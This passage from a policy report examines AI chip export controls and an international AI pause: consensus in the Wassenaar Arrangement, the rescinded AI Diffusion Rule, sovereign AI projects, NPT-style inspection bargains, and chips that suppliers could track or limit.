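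Making China a member of the supplier club could make the club's controls harder to update. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, included Russia as a founding member. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change to the list of controlled goods, and Goswami says this has made it harder to add new technologies. A treaty on AI chips would need frequent updates, because a threshold that covers today's best chips may miss a different design next year.

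### How long would the controls have to last?

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) points out that the value of controls depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, controls can hold China back when that matters most. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls may have sped that up.

This is a problem for advocates of a pause, because a pause deliberately delays advanced AI. Someone who expects advanced AI by 2029 can reasonably support controls that will hold until then, but the same controls may be far too weak for a treaty meant to delay it until 2047.

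Denial began for China in 2019, so it would have had eight years to work on replacements before a pause that began in 2027. The table applies the forecasts for a Chinese EUV machine to such a pause. For other countries, it uses the estimate that copying the chip supply chain would take more than a decade.

| Length of pause from 2027 | Could China make chips with its own EUV machines by the end? | Could a newly denied country copy the supply chain by the end? |
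|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Only if its government's project runs roughly to plan | No |
| 10 years | Uncertain, since forecasts run from 2028 to 2041 | Probably not |
| 20 years | Probably | Possibly, if it is large and technologically advanced |

The forecasts assume that chipmaking continues as it does now. If a treaty also froze the best chips at today's level, China could catch up sooner because the target would stop moving. Even a complete ban on Chinese imports of chipmaking tools would begin after China had already made substantial progress toward that level.

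Denial could therefore help a short pause but undermine a long one. Even if it created no new capable states, it would undermine a long pause if it led China to stop needing foreign supplies while the treaty still relied on that need.

### Gulf states, Europe and India

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the supply of AI chips worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, 18 close allies received preferential access, countries under an arms embargo faced an almost complete ban, and all other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

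Allies that Washington had put in the middle group criticized the rule. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Washington formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, along with the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Dropping the rule helped friendly countries, but Lawfare reports that it also helped leading Chinese AI companies reach billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips through the cloud. A narrower rule replaced it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. Holland & Knight says the United Arab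 Emirates (UAE) also faces a new licence requirement, though sales that involve only certain preapproved organisations are exempt.

A country outside the favoured groups may have trouble getting advanced chips even if it designs its own. Under the new rule, factories anywhere need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight expects this to immediately disrupt designers in Israel that lack approval.

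The AI Diffusion Rule is a poor test of whether denial creates new chipmakers, because it never took full effect. Many governments have since announced plans for "sovereign AI", but most of the money goes on data centres full of imported chips.

| Country or bloc | Main AI projects | Source of advanced AI chips | Own chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Falcon models, planned 5-gigawatt campus | American companies | None at home |
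| Saudi Arabia | State company HUMAIN, 2,200 megawatts of data centres planned | American companies | None |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported | TSMC-led plant in Germany planned for 12 nm and older |
| India | Models for Indian languages, a supercomputer paid for by the UAE | Imported | Plant planned for 28 nm and older |

The factories in Germany and India would supply industries such as carmaking and could not make competitive AI chips. ASML and Zeiss give Europe a great deal of influence over chipmaking, but not the ability to make its own AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country apart from the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability.

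Japan has the most ambitious new chip factory, and nobody is denying it the technology. Rapidus, a company backed by the Japanese government, is trying to make 2 nm chips with technology from IBM and an EUV machine from ASML. If it succeeds, another country will be able to make the most advanced chips because its allies helped it.

Third countries can become capable in AI much sooner by buying chips than by learning to make them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. At that rate, the UAE's planned campus could power roughly 3 to 4 million chips. The largest existing cluster they mention, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 550,000. If the UAE controlled the campus itself and could hire the researchers, it might become a capable state without a chip industry. Refusing to sell it the chips would, in this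 case, keep the number of capable states down.

But fear of being cut off can still push a friendly country towards alternatives. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply its most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly distinguish foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

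Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service after that. They argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. The comparison works best for Europe, because GLONASS began as a Soviet military system, which Moscow would have wanted even if civilian GPS had been reliable. Even a group of rich allies with a space industry took 14 years to get from approving Galileo in 2002 to starting limited services in 2016.

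Most countries can protect themselves against losing access to American models more cheaply, by keeping copies of open models and running them in domestic data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski say this would cost from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. It would not enable these countries to train frontier models, but it would give them a fallback, and so perhaps less reason to build a whole industry.

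### Help in return for inspections

The members of a pause could combine denial with an offer to supply technology to outsiders who accept conditions, as nuclear suppliers have done for decades. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and open their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. In return, they can get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

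Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that regulated frontier AI effectively could buy state-of-the-art chips. He argues that members would have a lasting reason to comply because these chips are hard to stockpile. Unlike the present controls, the agreement would also give China a way to regain access to chips, if others could verify its assurances.

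He expects some resistance. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which import large numbers of advanced chips but do not yet have effective rules for frontier AI, might resent losing access. The nuclear treaty's record is mixed. Most members never tried to build a bomb, but Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they belonged to it, and North Korea left before its first test. Researchers disagree about whether help with civilian nuclear technology makes weapons more likely.

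Ansari thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful but limited. Border guards can detect radioactive material but cannot detect a smuggled chip in the same way. The nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps. Once someone has copied a model's weights, inspectors cannot recover every copy.

The bargain is also harder to apply to AI because the same chips can usually both run a finished model and train a new one. Nuclear suppliers can provide fuel that runs a power station but is far too weak for a bomb. But a supplier that sells AI chips for peaceful use is also selling the means to break the pause, unless it can control how the buyer uses them.

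### Sales meant to keep the buyer dependent

Other supporters of sales care less about inspections than about keeping foreign customers on American technology. RealClearMarkets (2026) argues that the United States helps shape technical standards when developers around the world build on its chips, and loses that influence when they go elsewhere. The Trump administration's decision to let China buy the H200 under conditions followed a similar logic. The Cipher Brief describes the decision as a bet on keeping some leverage through controlled access, and reports critics' fear that American companies could finance the Chinese AI meant to make them obsolete.

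This approach probably kept China dependent before 2019, when Huawei still bought its best chips from TSMC. It no longer worked with the H200, because Beijing blocked most of the imports. Jordamøn argues that years of restrictions had taught Beijing not to buy. The restrictions cannot be the only reason for the block, but they removed the main commercial argument against replacing foreign chips. A supplier that has cut off a customer cannot count on making it dependent again by resuming sales.

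Even supporters of export controls accept that the controls strengthen a target country's incentive to make its own chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the drawbacks of export restrictions. Ansari cites *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2026) on how the targets of strict controls adapt.

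A control can be so strict that it creates a rival, as the entry condition used earlier shows. In that invented example, a domestic chipmaker needed 30 per cent of the market to cover its fixed cost of $3 billion, and a complete ban on foreign chips gave it 60 per cent. If the foreign government instead bans only the newest chips and the domestic maker can win 25 per cent, its expected profit before the fixed cost is $2.5 billion. That is less than the fixed cost, so it stays out of the market, whereas it would enter under the complete ban.

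That result depends on customers being free to choose. If the domestic government reserves half the market for local chips, the maker can expect $5 billion and will enter even if foreign suppliers withhold nothing. This is closer to China's position in 2026. Stricter controls on chipmaking tools, unlike those on chips, discourage entry because the maker must pay to develop its own tools. The example therefore favours withholding tools while selling some finished chips, at least to countries that have not already decided to replace foreign chips.

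### Chips that the supplier can track or limit

Selling finished chips is a problem for a pause because buyers can train models on them. Suppliers could reduce this risk if they could track each chip's location or limit what it did. The Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April 2026, is a modest version of this approach. Chatham House says it seeks to stop companies or middlemen from illegally diverting American chips to foreign adversaries, especially China.

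Other proposals would build limits into the chip, which might stop after a set number of operations or work only with a valid licence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them to find faults and users can reach them through the chip's built-in software. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari expects a few allied countries to dominate chipmaking only until sometime between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves almost no room for delay.

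Buyers may also refuse chips that a foreign government can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. Buyers have more to fear when a supplier keeps more control over its chips, which gives them a stronger reason to develop domestic ones.

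Buyers might be less afraid if several governments shared the control. Ansari discusses a proposal by Petrie and colleagues in which a large training run would need a licence from a majority of a defined group of governments, so no single country could switch off everyone else's chips. This would fit better in a treaty than in an American export rule, but governments would still have to agree on who belonged to the group.

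The "hardwired pause" that the three Berkeley professors proposed would go further, because its chips could run approved models but not train frontier ones. If such chips worked, suppliers could sell them freely to countries outside the treaty without enabling frontier training, and those countries would have less reason to build their own industries. Engineers would first have to make the limits hard to remove, even for a government with years to work on the chips in its own laboratories.
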